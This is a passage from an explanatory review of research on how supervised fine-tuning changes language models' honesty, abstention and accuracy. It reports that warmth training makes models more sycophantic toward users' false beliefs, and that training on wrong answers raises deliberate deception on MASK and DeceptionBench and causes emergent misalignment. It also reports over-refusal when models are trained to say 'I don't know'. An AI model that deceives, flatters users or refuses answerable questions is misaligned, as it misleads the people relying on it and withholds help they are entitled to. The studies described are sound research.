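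The refusal direction changed much more. Du and colleagues found it by comparing activations for 128 harmful requests with those for 128 harmless ones. The base model's direction bore little resemblance to those of the SFT and instruct models. Removing the instruct model's own direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Removing the base model's direction from the SFT model left it refusing 99% of harmful requests.

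So post-training can leave a judgement intact while changing the behaviour that depends on it, which is the pattern Shi and colleagues propose for honesty. But this direction concerns dangerous requests. A model may use quite different mechanisms to refuse to discuss explosives and to admit that it doesn't know a birth date, and Du and colleagues didn't look for a direction for "I don't know".

The researchers also compared the base and post-trained models' entropy neurons, which spread a model's probability more widely or concentrate it without changing which token is most likely. They identified ten in the last layer of each model by choosing neurons with large weights and little effect on the relative scores of different tokens. The two models had largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar properties, which is evidence that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence.

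### Larger shifts after training on new facts

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report less reassuring results in *SEAT*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on facts neither model could have known. Two datasets, PISTOL and TOFU, contain invented facts, and a third contains questions about news from the first half of 2025, after both models' training data ended. They trained each model until it could reproduce the answers almost perfectly. People then judged whether each model properly admitted ignorance when asked other questions it had no way of answering.

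| Training method | Llama: PISTOL | Llama: TOFU | Llama: news | Qwen: PISTOL | Qwen: TOFU | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 4.7% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

Full fine-tuning eliminated abstention. Before fine-tuning, Llama replied to a question about a death announced in April 2025 (the correct answer was Pope Francis) by saying it had no information and asking for context. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, it replied "The death of a 14-year-old boy," and the LoRA version named Ringo Starr.

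Shi and colleagues' HotpotQA model, by contrast, still abstained on about 41% of unanswerable questions. The tests differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the training data may explain the gap. Every answer in Shen and colleagues' data confidently stated an unknown fact, and according to the imitation argument, such data should lead to the most guessing.

The researchers also used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most, to plot the Llama model's activations for different kinds of question. In the original model, questions about well-known facts formed one group and questions about invented facts another. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, questions about the TOFU facts, which the model had never seen, overlapped completely with those about well-known and newly learned facts. LoRA reduced the separation similarly.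 An earlier version of the work, *Don't Make It Up* (2025), describes this as a "substantial activation displacement" that undermines the model's "ignorance awareness".

Shen and colleagues support the link between displacement and lost abstention with an inequality:

$$|A(\theta) - A(\theta_0)| \le C\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert$$

*A* is the model's average tendency to abstain on questions *x* that it can't answer, θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, *h* is the final activation, and *C* reflects how strongly the output responds to changes in *h*. Abstention can't change much unless the activations change, though they can change a lot without affecting abstention. The inequality doesn't show whether the model has lost the information or only stopped acting on it.

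Their remedy, SEAT, limits the movement in two ways. It freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the weights. It also copies each training example, replaces the real subject with an invented name, and penalises the model if its predictions on the copy drift from the original model's. The penalty has the same form as in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, but it applies to unfamiliar names. It trains the model to learn about one person without starting to answer questions about people it doesn't know.

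In the Llama model trained on PISTOL, the penalty alone preserved 63.0% abstention, freezing alone 80.6%, and the two together 95.4%. Models trained with SEAT still answered 99.1% of questions about well-known facts correctly, so they weren't refusing everything. They had also learned nearly all of the new facts, so fine-tuning can add knowledge without removing abstention.

The choice of weights to freeze mattered only when there was no penalty. Without it, freezing the 80% with the highest Fisher information for abstention gave 90.5%, compared with 80.6% for a random choice. With the penalty, both gave about 95%. Like Shi and colleagues' result with random neurons, this suggests that abstention depends on weights spread across the network.

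### How both findings could be true

Shi and colleagues report that the boundary between answerable and unanswerable questions survives fine-tuning, while Shen and colleagues report that it disappears. They may disagree partly because they looked for it in different ways.

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the questions. Suppose a model abstains whenever an internal score is above zero. Two unanswerable questions score 3 and 1, and two answerable ones score −1 and −3, so the model abstains on only the unanswerable ones. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 4, the unanswerable questions score −1 and −3 and the answerable ones −5 and −7. A probe still ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the model no longer abstains on any of them.

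A large shift can thus leave the ranking intact, and the resulting model would confidently answer everything. Shi and colleagues' stable *d*′ values fit this account, since they suggest that the repair moved the threshold more than it improved the ranking. A direct test would apply the original model's probe, with its original cut-off, to the fine-tuned model and count how many unanswerable questions the probe still flags. If the AUROC stayed high while that count fell sharply, the likely cause would be a shift common to all questions.

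The groups merged in Shen and colleagues' plots, so the plots seem to show more than a common shift. But a plot of principal components can miss a separation that a trained probe would find. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the direction that best separated factual from hallucinated answers reached an AUROC of 0.834 by itself but accounted for less than 3% of the total variation in the activations, so a plot of the directions with the most variation could easily leave it out. Training probes on Shen and colleagues' models before and after fine-tuning would show whether the boundary between the groups had disappeared.

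The difference might also be real. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA mostly teaches a task, and the model already knows many of the facts involved. Memorising thousands of unfamiliar facts changes what the model knows, and may make it harder for the model to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In that case Shi and colleagues would be right about ordinary task training, but their repair might not work on a model that had learned many new facts.

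### Facts that are stored but out of reach

A model's replies can also be a poor guide to whether it still knows an answer. It may get a fact wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but cannot recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), named after these two explanations, concludes that recall limits the factual accuracy of today's leading models more than storage does.

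*Inside-Out* (2025) offers a way to measure the difference. For a question *q*, it takes every pair of one right answer *a* and one wrong answer *b*, and counts how often a scoring method *S* ranks the right one higher:

$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\bigr]$$

*A* and *B* are the sets of right and wrong answers. The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives each answer, or internal, such as the output of a probe on its activations. If the model gives the right birth year a higher probability than three of four wrong ones, *K* is 0.75. If the probe scores it above all four, *K* is 1, and the difference of 0.25 is hidden knowledge.

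In three open models, the internal score exceeded the external one by an average of 40% in relative terms. For some questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe learns from labelled answers, so it may contribute some of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can hardly be the source of facts that were not in its training data.

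This complicates the labels used in much of the research on SFT. Gekhman and colleagues called a fact Unknown if none of 170 answers was right, but the model may have already stored some of those facts without being able to recall them. Training on Unknown facts would then partly make stored facts easier to recall, and the measured harm would be an average over facts the model had stored and facts that were new to it.

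The same method could show whether Kaplan and colleagues' models still stored the locations of the cities they put in the wrong country. If a probe trained before fine-tuning still ranked the right country first, the model would have the fact stored but be unable to retrieve it. A brief round of training on related facts might then restore the correct answer.

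## How the tone and accuracy of training answers carry over

A model can also start stating falsehoods about things it can easily recall. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on every word of the example answers, including their reassurance, authoritative tone and careless mistakes. These can affect its answers on subjects the examples never mention.

Fine-tuning can lead a model to give a false answer to a plainly worded question, and the model may have no way of detecting the error. Or the model may answer the plain question correctly but say something else when the user is upset, holds a mistaken belief or wants a lie. The second failure is more clearly dishonest, because the model had the right answer available.

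### Training models to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five instruct models to sound warmer: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. To make the training data, they instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 user-shared conversations, adding empathy, reassurance and validation of the user's feelings while keeping every factual detail unchanged. An earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives these instructions.

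After training each model on this data for two passes, the researchers compared it with its original version on four tests. MedQA consists of medical exam questions, which they reworded as questions about a relative. Disinfo prompts a model to promote conspiracy theories.

| Test | Questions | Increase in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 500 | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | 125 | 5.4 points |
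| TriviaQA | 500 | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After adjusting for model and task, Ibrahim and colleagues found an average increase of 7.43 percentage points in the warm models. Their abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, more than any average in the table, so those figures presumably describe particular models or conditions. The researchers excluded replies in which a model declined to answer, except on Disinfo, where declining counted as correct. The results therefore don't show whether warm models admit ignorance less often.

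The researchers then added a mistaken belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher on the plain questions. Since the questions were otherwise the same, a model's error rate could rise only if it gave up right answers when the user disagreed. Roughly 4 of the 11 points therefore come from the warm models changing more answers to suit the user than the originals did. The other 7 or so were already present on the plain questions.

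When the user expressed sadness but no belief, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user deferred to the model.

Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. But the researchers didn't test whether the models could detect their own errors on plain questions, for example by asking them to check their answers in a new conversation.

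### The cold control

Any further SFT can change an instruct model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 percentage points lower than those of the original models. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

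This is good evidence that the tone caused the increase in errors, since the conversations were the same and, for the two open models, Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, so were the training settings. The GPT-4o comparison is less well controlled because the researchers used a lower learning rate for the cold version, whose training was unstable. Reply length explains little of the increase. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

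Prompting the original models to be warm, without any training, also made them less accurate, by up to 14 points for Qwen when the user stated a false belief. The effect was smaller and less consistent than that of SFT. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't have damaged stored facts, and at least some of the accuracy loss must come from how the models answered.

### Why a tone might bring agreement with it

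Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm wording and accommodating behaviour occur together in the human text from which models learn. People who are comforting a friend often avoid contradicting them. A simple formula shows how SFT could exploit this link:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose that in pre-training text, comforting speakers agree with false claims 40% of the time and neutral speakers 10% of the time. A model that gives 20% weight to the comforting manner and 80% to the neutral one agrees with 16% of false claims. If supervised fine-tuning raises the comforting manner's weight to 90% and changes nothing else, the model agrees with 37% of them, even if none of the fine-tuning answers agreed with a false claim.

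The numbers are invented, and the experiments didn't measure these weights inside the models. A simpler possible explanation is that GPT-4o added small concessions to mistaken users when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, too few to rule out rare concessions.

### Copying a stronger model's authority

An older experiment found that SFT can make a model sound like an expert without giving it the expertise. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers. GPT-4 judged that 57% of LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone before this training and 98% to 99% did afterwards, about the same as for ChatGPT. Crowdworkers rated around 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

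Scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions typed into a search engine, moved the other way unless the training data was similar to the test:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's questions and short answers, similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Part of the pattern may come from the scoring, which required an exact match with the reference answer. This favors models trained on short answers over models trained on conversations, which tend to reply in full sentences. The researchers thought that a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests contributed to the losses.

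The style still misled readers. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was entirely wrong. Errors like this are probably of the first kind, since a small model without an understanding of the subject can't correct itself.

### Current distilled models

Developers now make many small reasoning models by distillation, which here means SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compares five of these models with the models they were fine-tuned from. The table gives accuracy before and after distillation.

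| Distilled model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

The average of the two scores fell for every model, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Four other reasoning models, trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning, improved on both tests. But models trained with reinforcement learning alone mostly lost accuracy, and one fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

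Accuracy doesn't distinguish fabrication from honest abstention, but Yao and colleagues also trained probes to read the models' uncertainty from their activations, and found that the distilled models had lost part of that information. This is some of the most direct evidence that SFT can leave a model less able to detect its own errors. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found no such loss when they probed ordinary instruct models on ready-made answers.

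Distilled models seem to copy the appearance of careful reasoning better than the reasoning itself. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely a model's effort tracks how hard people find a problem. The correlation was 0.640 for DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, and 0.534 for the students' base models, but 0.341 for the students after distillation.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes student models that reached the right answer partway through a problem, began an unnecessary check with words like "Wait, let me verify", and then switched to a wrong answer. When the teacher model continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time. The students had copied the habit of checking without the skill. Ignorance doesn't explain their errors, because they had already worked out the right answer.

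SFT on reasoning doesn't always make a model overconfident. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* that reasoning models made by SFT declined 73.55% of questions about events in 2023, which their training data covered, and 77.39% of questions about late 2025, which it did not. They answered almost none of the questions in either set correctly. The two rates differ by less than 4 points, so these models declined almost regardless of what they could have known.

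### False answers that spread to other subjects

A model that copies the manner of its training answers may also copy their carelessness. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that SFT on insecure code led models to give harmful replies on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned after SFT on incorrect advice in any of several fields, but not after SFT on correct advice in the same fields. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

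*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect extends to honesty. It used MASK, a benchmark in which a model first answers a neutral question, to establish what it believes, and then faces a situation that encourages it to lie. In one example, the model knows that a product is under investigation for harmful substances but tells a customer that the product is healthy. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie.

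The table shows Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's score on the part of MASK where the prompt supplies the relevant facts. The model scored 58.8% before this training.

| Field of the training answers | Correct answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 43.1% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.8% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Medicine | 74.5% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Finance | 64.2% | 24.1% | 18.2% |
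| Law | 65.7% | 26.6% | 16.8% |

Training on wrong answers cut the score by about half or more in four of the five fields, compared with training on correct answers in the same field. Llama 3.1 8B lost a similar amount on finance and law. The exception was code, where correct code lowered the score more than insecure code did. On Disinfo, which is also part of MASK, wrong medical answers raised Qwen's score from 85.6% to 98.4%, so false training answers don't make a model lie more in every situation.

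The scoring also doesn't clearly separate lies from mistakes. Hu and colleagues checked whether a reply under pressure agreed with the model's neutral answer "or the ground truth", so a mistake may sometimes have counted as a lie. A model that has become erratic would also contradict itself without pressure. Asking each neutral question twice, in different words, would show how much of the effect is inconsistency.

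Their second benchmark, DeceptionBench, separates the failures better because it counts a reply as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning matches its neutral answer and its final answer contradicts both. Llama was deceptive in 22.2% of cases after SFT on correct medical answers, 29.4% after subtly wrong ones and 34.5% after severely wrong ones. But when Qwen was trained on mathematics answers, severely wrong ones led to slightly less deception than correct ones (20.0% compared with 21.7%).

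SFT on wrong answers also made both models less willing to admit ignorance when they faced unanswerable questions.

### How much bad data it takes

Few developers would train a model entirely on wrong answers, but some errors get into almost any large dataset. Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into 10,000 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's honesty scores on three parts of MASK. The last part encourages the model to give misleading statistics.

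| Wrong answers added | Supplied facts | Disinfo | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 47.8% | 48.0% | 70.8% |
| 0% | 62.8% | 42.4% | 29.2% |
| 1% | 50.4% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| 2% | 43.1% | 28.0% | 18.8% |
| 5% | 44.2% | 28.0% | 24.0% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 39.2% | 17.7% |
| 20% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 15.6% |
| 30% | 35.8% | 28.8% | 21.9% |

Adding 1% wrong answers, about 100 examples, lowered the score by 12.4 points on supplied facts and 13.6 points on Disinfo (17 of 125 prompts), compared with training on the clean data alone. Larger shares lowered the supplied-facts score further, though not with every increase.

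Training on data with 1% wrong answers looks much less harmful when the result is compared with the model before fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues write that it lowered Llama's honesty by 8%, but in their table the score on supplied facts is 2.6 points higher than before. Qwen was more sensitive, and its score fell 25% below its original level. On the statistics prompts, the clean data did more harm than the wrong answers, cutting Llama's score by 41.6 points. That data had no false answers added to it, so ordinary SFT can also make an instruct model more willing to contradict itself.

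The DeceptionBench results show no comparable threshold. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with clean data, 21.1% with 5% wrong answers, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rose from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% wrong answers, a difference of about seven of the benchmark's 180 cases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that the problem persists at low levels of contamination, but that paper comes from the same Shanghai laboratory, so its support isn't fully independent.

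A developer would not notice the damage from standard tests. Llama's MMLU score was 69.8% after training on clean data and 69.5% when 20% of the training answers were wrong, and its scores in mathematics and coding rose slightly. The damage may sometimes be easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that SFT on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, although that result concerns harmful behaviour in general rather than honesty.

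Bad answers can also enter the training data through user ratings. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between Llama, acting as a therapist, and users who wanted either sound help or, in the case of "biased" users, support for a harmful wish such as returning to heavy drinking. They fine-tuned Llama on the 10,000 conversations that the users had rated highest. Its deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when a tenth were, 33.5% when half were and 36.5% when all were. The first increase is only about five cases, but the rise at higher shares is harder to dismiss. As in the warmth experiments, the training favoured replies that pleased the user, and the model became less honest on unrelated questions.

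## Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know"

SFT can also make a model more honest if the example answers admit ignorance where that particular model lacks the knowledge. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 Chat 13B on the same 8,000 general-knowledge questions. One copy, trained on correct answers to every question, never declined a test question it couldn't answer, while another, trained to apologise when it didn't know the answer, declined 48% of the test questions it couldn't answer. Both copies were trained with the same method and questions, so SFT does not inherently make models dishonest. But models trained to admit ignorance also decline some questions they could have answered, often more so when the kind of question is unfamiliar.

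### R-Tuning step by step

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, gave the approach its usual name, refusal-aware instruction tuning. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The base model answers every training question once.
2. The researchers compare its answer with the reference answer. The question counts as certain if the two match and as uncertain otherwise.
3. They keep the reference answer in both groups, but add the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" The training text then ends with "I am sure" for certain questions and "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.
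4. They fine-tune the model on all of this with the ordinary SFT loss, for one pass over the data.

The resulting model still gives an answer to every question, followed by a statement about whether to trust it. A variant called R-Tuning-R gets the model to abstain by replacing the answers to uncertain questions with phrases such as "It is impossible to know."

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA models on half of the subject areas in a dataset and tested them on both halves. They used MMLU and ParaRel, a set of short factual questions such as which country a politician is a citizen of. The table shows R-Tuning-R results for LLaMA 13B, in percent. The last two columns are calculated from the published answer rates and the base model's accuracy on the questions that the tuned model answered. A question is "known" here if the base model got it right.

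| Test questions | Answered | Accuracy when answering | Accuracy of ordinary SFT, all questions | Declines known | Declines unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 44.0 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 16.8 | 83.8 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30.2 | 76.1 | 41.8 | 39.7 | 85.7 |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 42.5 | 57.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 67.7 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48.3 | 67.3 | 51.2 | 36.5 | 65.4 |

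On familiar ParaRel subjects, the fine-tuned model declined about five in six of the questions that the base model got wrong and one in six of those it got right. On new subjects, it was just as likely to decline questions the base model got wrong, but more than twice as likely to decline those the base model got right.

The model was much worse at separating known from unknown questions on MMLU, though no worse on new subjects than on familiar ones. MMLU questions have four options, so a base model that knows nothing gets a quarter of them right by guessing, and labels based on a single answer will count many of these lucky guesses as knowledge. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, answered only 5.8% of the familiar MMLU questions and got 22.0% of those right, which is below chance.

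Greater honesty made the model much less useful. On familiar ParaRel subjects, the model trained with R-Tuning-R answered about 38% of all questions correctly and 6% incorrectly, compared with 67% and 33% after ordinary SFT.

The main version of R-Tuning is better evidence on why SFT makes models less honest, because its training data still contains every fact the model didn't know. Zhang and colleagues scored it by average precision, which ranks answers from most to least confident and averages the share that are right as the cut-off moves down the list. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons. For LLaMA 13B on new ParaRel subjects, R-Tuning scored 77.3% and ordinary SFT 64.1%. So a model can learn to flag its doubts while training on unknown facts, provided the examples show it how. This fits the imitation argument but is weak evidence about forgetting, since a model learns few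 of the unknown facts in one pass, and average precision also rises when a model simply gets more answers right.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that sorts the questions without reference answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. In all 12 comparisons, the model trained on these labels had a higher average precision than a model trained with ordinary SFT, whose confidence was measured by agreement among ten samples at test time.

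R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of questions nobody can answer, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary SFT. The researchers left out the answerable questions in these test sets, so the figures don't measure how often the models refused questions they could have answered. Ordinary SFT had inconsistent effects, lowering refusals on all three test sets for the 3B and 13B models but raising them on all three for the 7B model.

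### Alignment for Honesty

Yang and colleagues' scores for prudence, over-conservativeness and honesty can be written as formulas. Here *N* counts questions by the type of reply before and after training, and "idk" stands for a reply that admits ignorance:

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{idk}} + N_{\text{idk}\to\text{idk}}}{N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{idk}} + N_{\text{idk}\to\text{idk}} + N_{\text{wrong}\to\text{wrong}} + N_{\text{idk}\to\text{wrong}}}$$

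$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{N_{\text{right}\to\text{idk}}}{N_{\text{right}\to\text{right}} + N_{\text{right}\to\text{wrong}} + N_{\text{right}\to\text{idk}}}$$

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\bigr)$$

Neither fraction includes questions that the model newly gets right. If the model now gets a known question wrong, the researchers don't count the answer as dishonest, because they wanted to keep forgetting separate from dishonesty.

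They sampled ten answers to each training question from TriviaQA and tried several ways of turning these into examples:

- Absolute: if at least one of the ten answers is right, the training answer is one of the model's own right answers. Otherwise it is an apology for being unable to answer.
- Confidence: the same, but each known answer begins with a statement of confidence based on how many of the ten were right. One version uses numbers ("I'm about 90% confident") and the other uses words.
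- Multisample: all ten answers go into the training data, with an apology in place of each wrong one. A question the model gets right nine times out of ten appears nine times with an answer and once with an apology.

The table gives results, in percent, for Llama 2 Chat 13B on TriviaQA and on a set of unambiguous search-engine questions that the researchers didn't train on. "Prompt only" means the model received no further training, just an instruction that it may decline to answer.

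| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy | Prudence, new set | Over-conservativeness, new set | Accuracy, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 73.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 49.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0 | 0 | 71.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 45.2 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 19.8 | 5.0 | 46.9 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 | 31.0 | 9.8 | 47.5 |
| Confidence, numbers | 61.1 | 12.4 | 69.8 | 47.3 | 12.2 | 47.0 |
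| Confidence, words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 | 51.1 | 13.6 | 49.5 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 | 64.7 | 24.4 | 44.3 |

Multisample is the most cautious, probably because its examples teach the model to apologise as often as it would have been wrong. The researchers tested each model on its single most probable reply, so a Multisample model should decline once an apology is more probable than its best answer, perhaps when it is right about half the time. Absolute is designed to make the model decline only when it is almost always wrong.

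The original model had no abstention to lose on these tests, so they can't show whether ordinary SFT removes it. Yang and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to the cause of the drop. They had the model write 1,000 easy questions and answer them, and it got all of them right when asked again. Its accuracy fell to 87.7% after ordinary SFT and 95.9% after Absolute training. The two training sets differed only in the answers to unknown questions, about a quarter of the data, so training on correct answers to those questions instead of apologies lowered the model's accuracy on things it knew well by about 8 points. Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling test pointed to the same conclusion. Neither result shows whether the drop came from guessing or forgetting, because replacing a correct answer with an apology removes both the example of a confident answer and the new fact.

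Some of the over-refusal on these easy questions is less serious than it appears, because the replies also contained the right answer. Of the Multisample model's replies, 9.4% included an admission of ignorance and 96.2% contained the right answer, so at least 5.6% must have done both, which is more than half of the apparent refusals.

Fine-tuning barely reduced general helpfulness. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated the original model's replies 8.62 on average, the Confidence model's (in words) 8.61 and the Multisample model's 8.56. The requests were for tasks such as summaries and creative writing, where a model seldom has reason to say that it doesn't know. The main drawback is that the fine-tuned models stop answering some factual questions.

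### Why models decline too much

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, trace over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. The first, static conflict, arises when similar questions receive opposite labels. For example, a model may know that O'Hare airport is in Chicago but wrongly place Chicago Rockford airport there too. The training data then keeps the answer to the O'Hare question but labels the Rockford question "I don't know", although the model represents the two questions in almost the same way. Training on both pushes the model to decline questions about Chicago's airports in general, including the one it could answer. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of "I don't know" examples that had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.97) among the answered ones, and found substantial overlap for several models and datasets.

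Dynamic conflict occurs when an "I don't know" label becomes outdated during training. Researchers assign the label because the original model failed the question, but the model may become able to answer it as training proceeds. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct only on the MMLU questions that it already answered best. Among questions where the model had initially given the correct letter a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. This figure includes even a rise from 0.20 to 0.21, so the share that became answerable could be far below 69%. Zhang and colleagues provide clearer evidence. Ordinary SFT raised LLaMA 13B's accuracy on familiar ParaRel subjects from 41.5% to 66.5%, so by the end of training the model could answer many questions that the base model had failed.

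Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, chooses the training examples in stages:

1. Measure how often the original model is right on each question, and how certain it is. For open questions, certainty is the average similarity between ten sampled answers.
2. Fine-tune a trial copy on the questions that the model knows best, then measure again.
3. Among the questions the original model failed, drop those on which the trial copy improved or stayed level.
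4. Of what remains, keep the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest. Label the unknown ones "I don't know" and fine-tune the original model.

Step 3 removes labels that are likely to become outdated, and step 4 removes many of the near-identical pairs. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) addresses the same problem by taking labels from the model's internal beliefs.

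The table compares CRaFT with relabelling by correctness alone, for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each cell gives the percentages of all questions that the model got right, got wrong and declined to answer. The researchers trained the model on MMLU for the first two tests and on TriviaQA for the last two.

| Test | Original model | Correctness alone | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 / 0 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 |
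| ARC-Challenge (new) | 80.6 / 19.5 / 0 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 / 0 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |
| Natural Questions (new) | 40.3 / 59.7 / 0 | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

Zhu and colleagues say that CRaFT reduces over-refusal, but in three of these four tests it declined more questions and gave fewer right answers. It did the same in all four tests on Llama 2 7B Chat. Its advantage lies in making fewer errors, which their score rewards:

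$$\text{THS} = P_{\text{right}} - P_{\text{wrong}}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{right}}^{\text{orig}}}{P_{\text{wrong}}^{\text{orig}}}$$

The two *P*s on the left are the trained model's shares of right and wrong answers, and the fraction uses the original model's shares. On MMLU the fraction is about 2, so avoiding one wrong answer offsets losing two right ones. CRaFT reduced the share of right answers by 10.6 points and the share of wrong answers by 12.0 points, and its score rose from 20.4 to 34.0. A user who cared equally about getting right answers and avoiding wrong ones would see almost no difference.

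Using certainty without the trial run brought the share of right answers on TriviaQA back up from 45.4% to 49.1%. But wrong answers also rose, from 13.2% to 18.0%, so the model had partly just become more willing to answer. The proportions of the training data also matter. Every relabelled training set had four "I don't know" examples for each answered one, so a model that can't tell the two groups of questions apart would learn to decline 80% of the time.

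### Transfer to new topics

Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but on Natural Questions, refusal training did little to improve the accuracy of the answers the model still gave. The original Llama 3 model answered every question and was right 40.3% of the time. After fine-tuning on data relabelled by correctness, it declined 57% of the questions and was right on 40.2% of the rest. CRaFT raised this only to 40.9%. Refusal training may have made the model more selective but also weakened its recall, since ordinary SFT on TriviaQA cut accuracy on answered questions to about 30%. Still, telling the original model to say "I don't know" when appropriate gave 44.6% accuracy on the questions it answered, and many more right answers in total.

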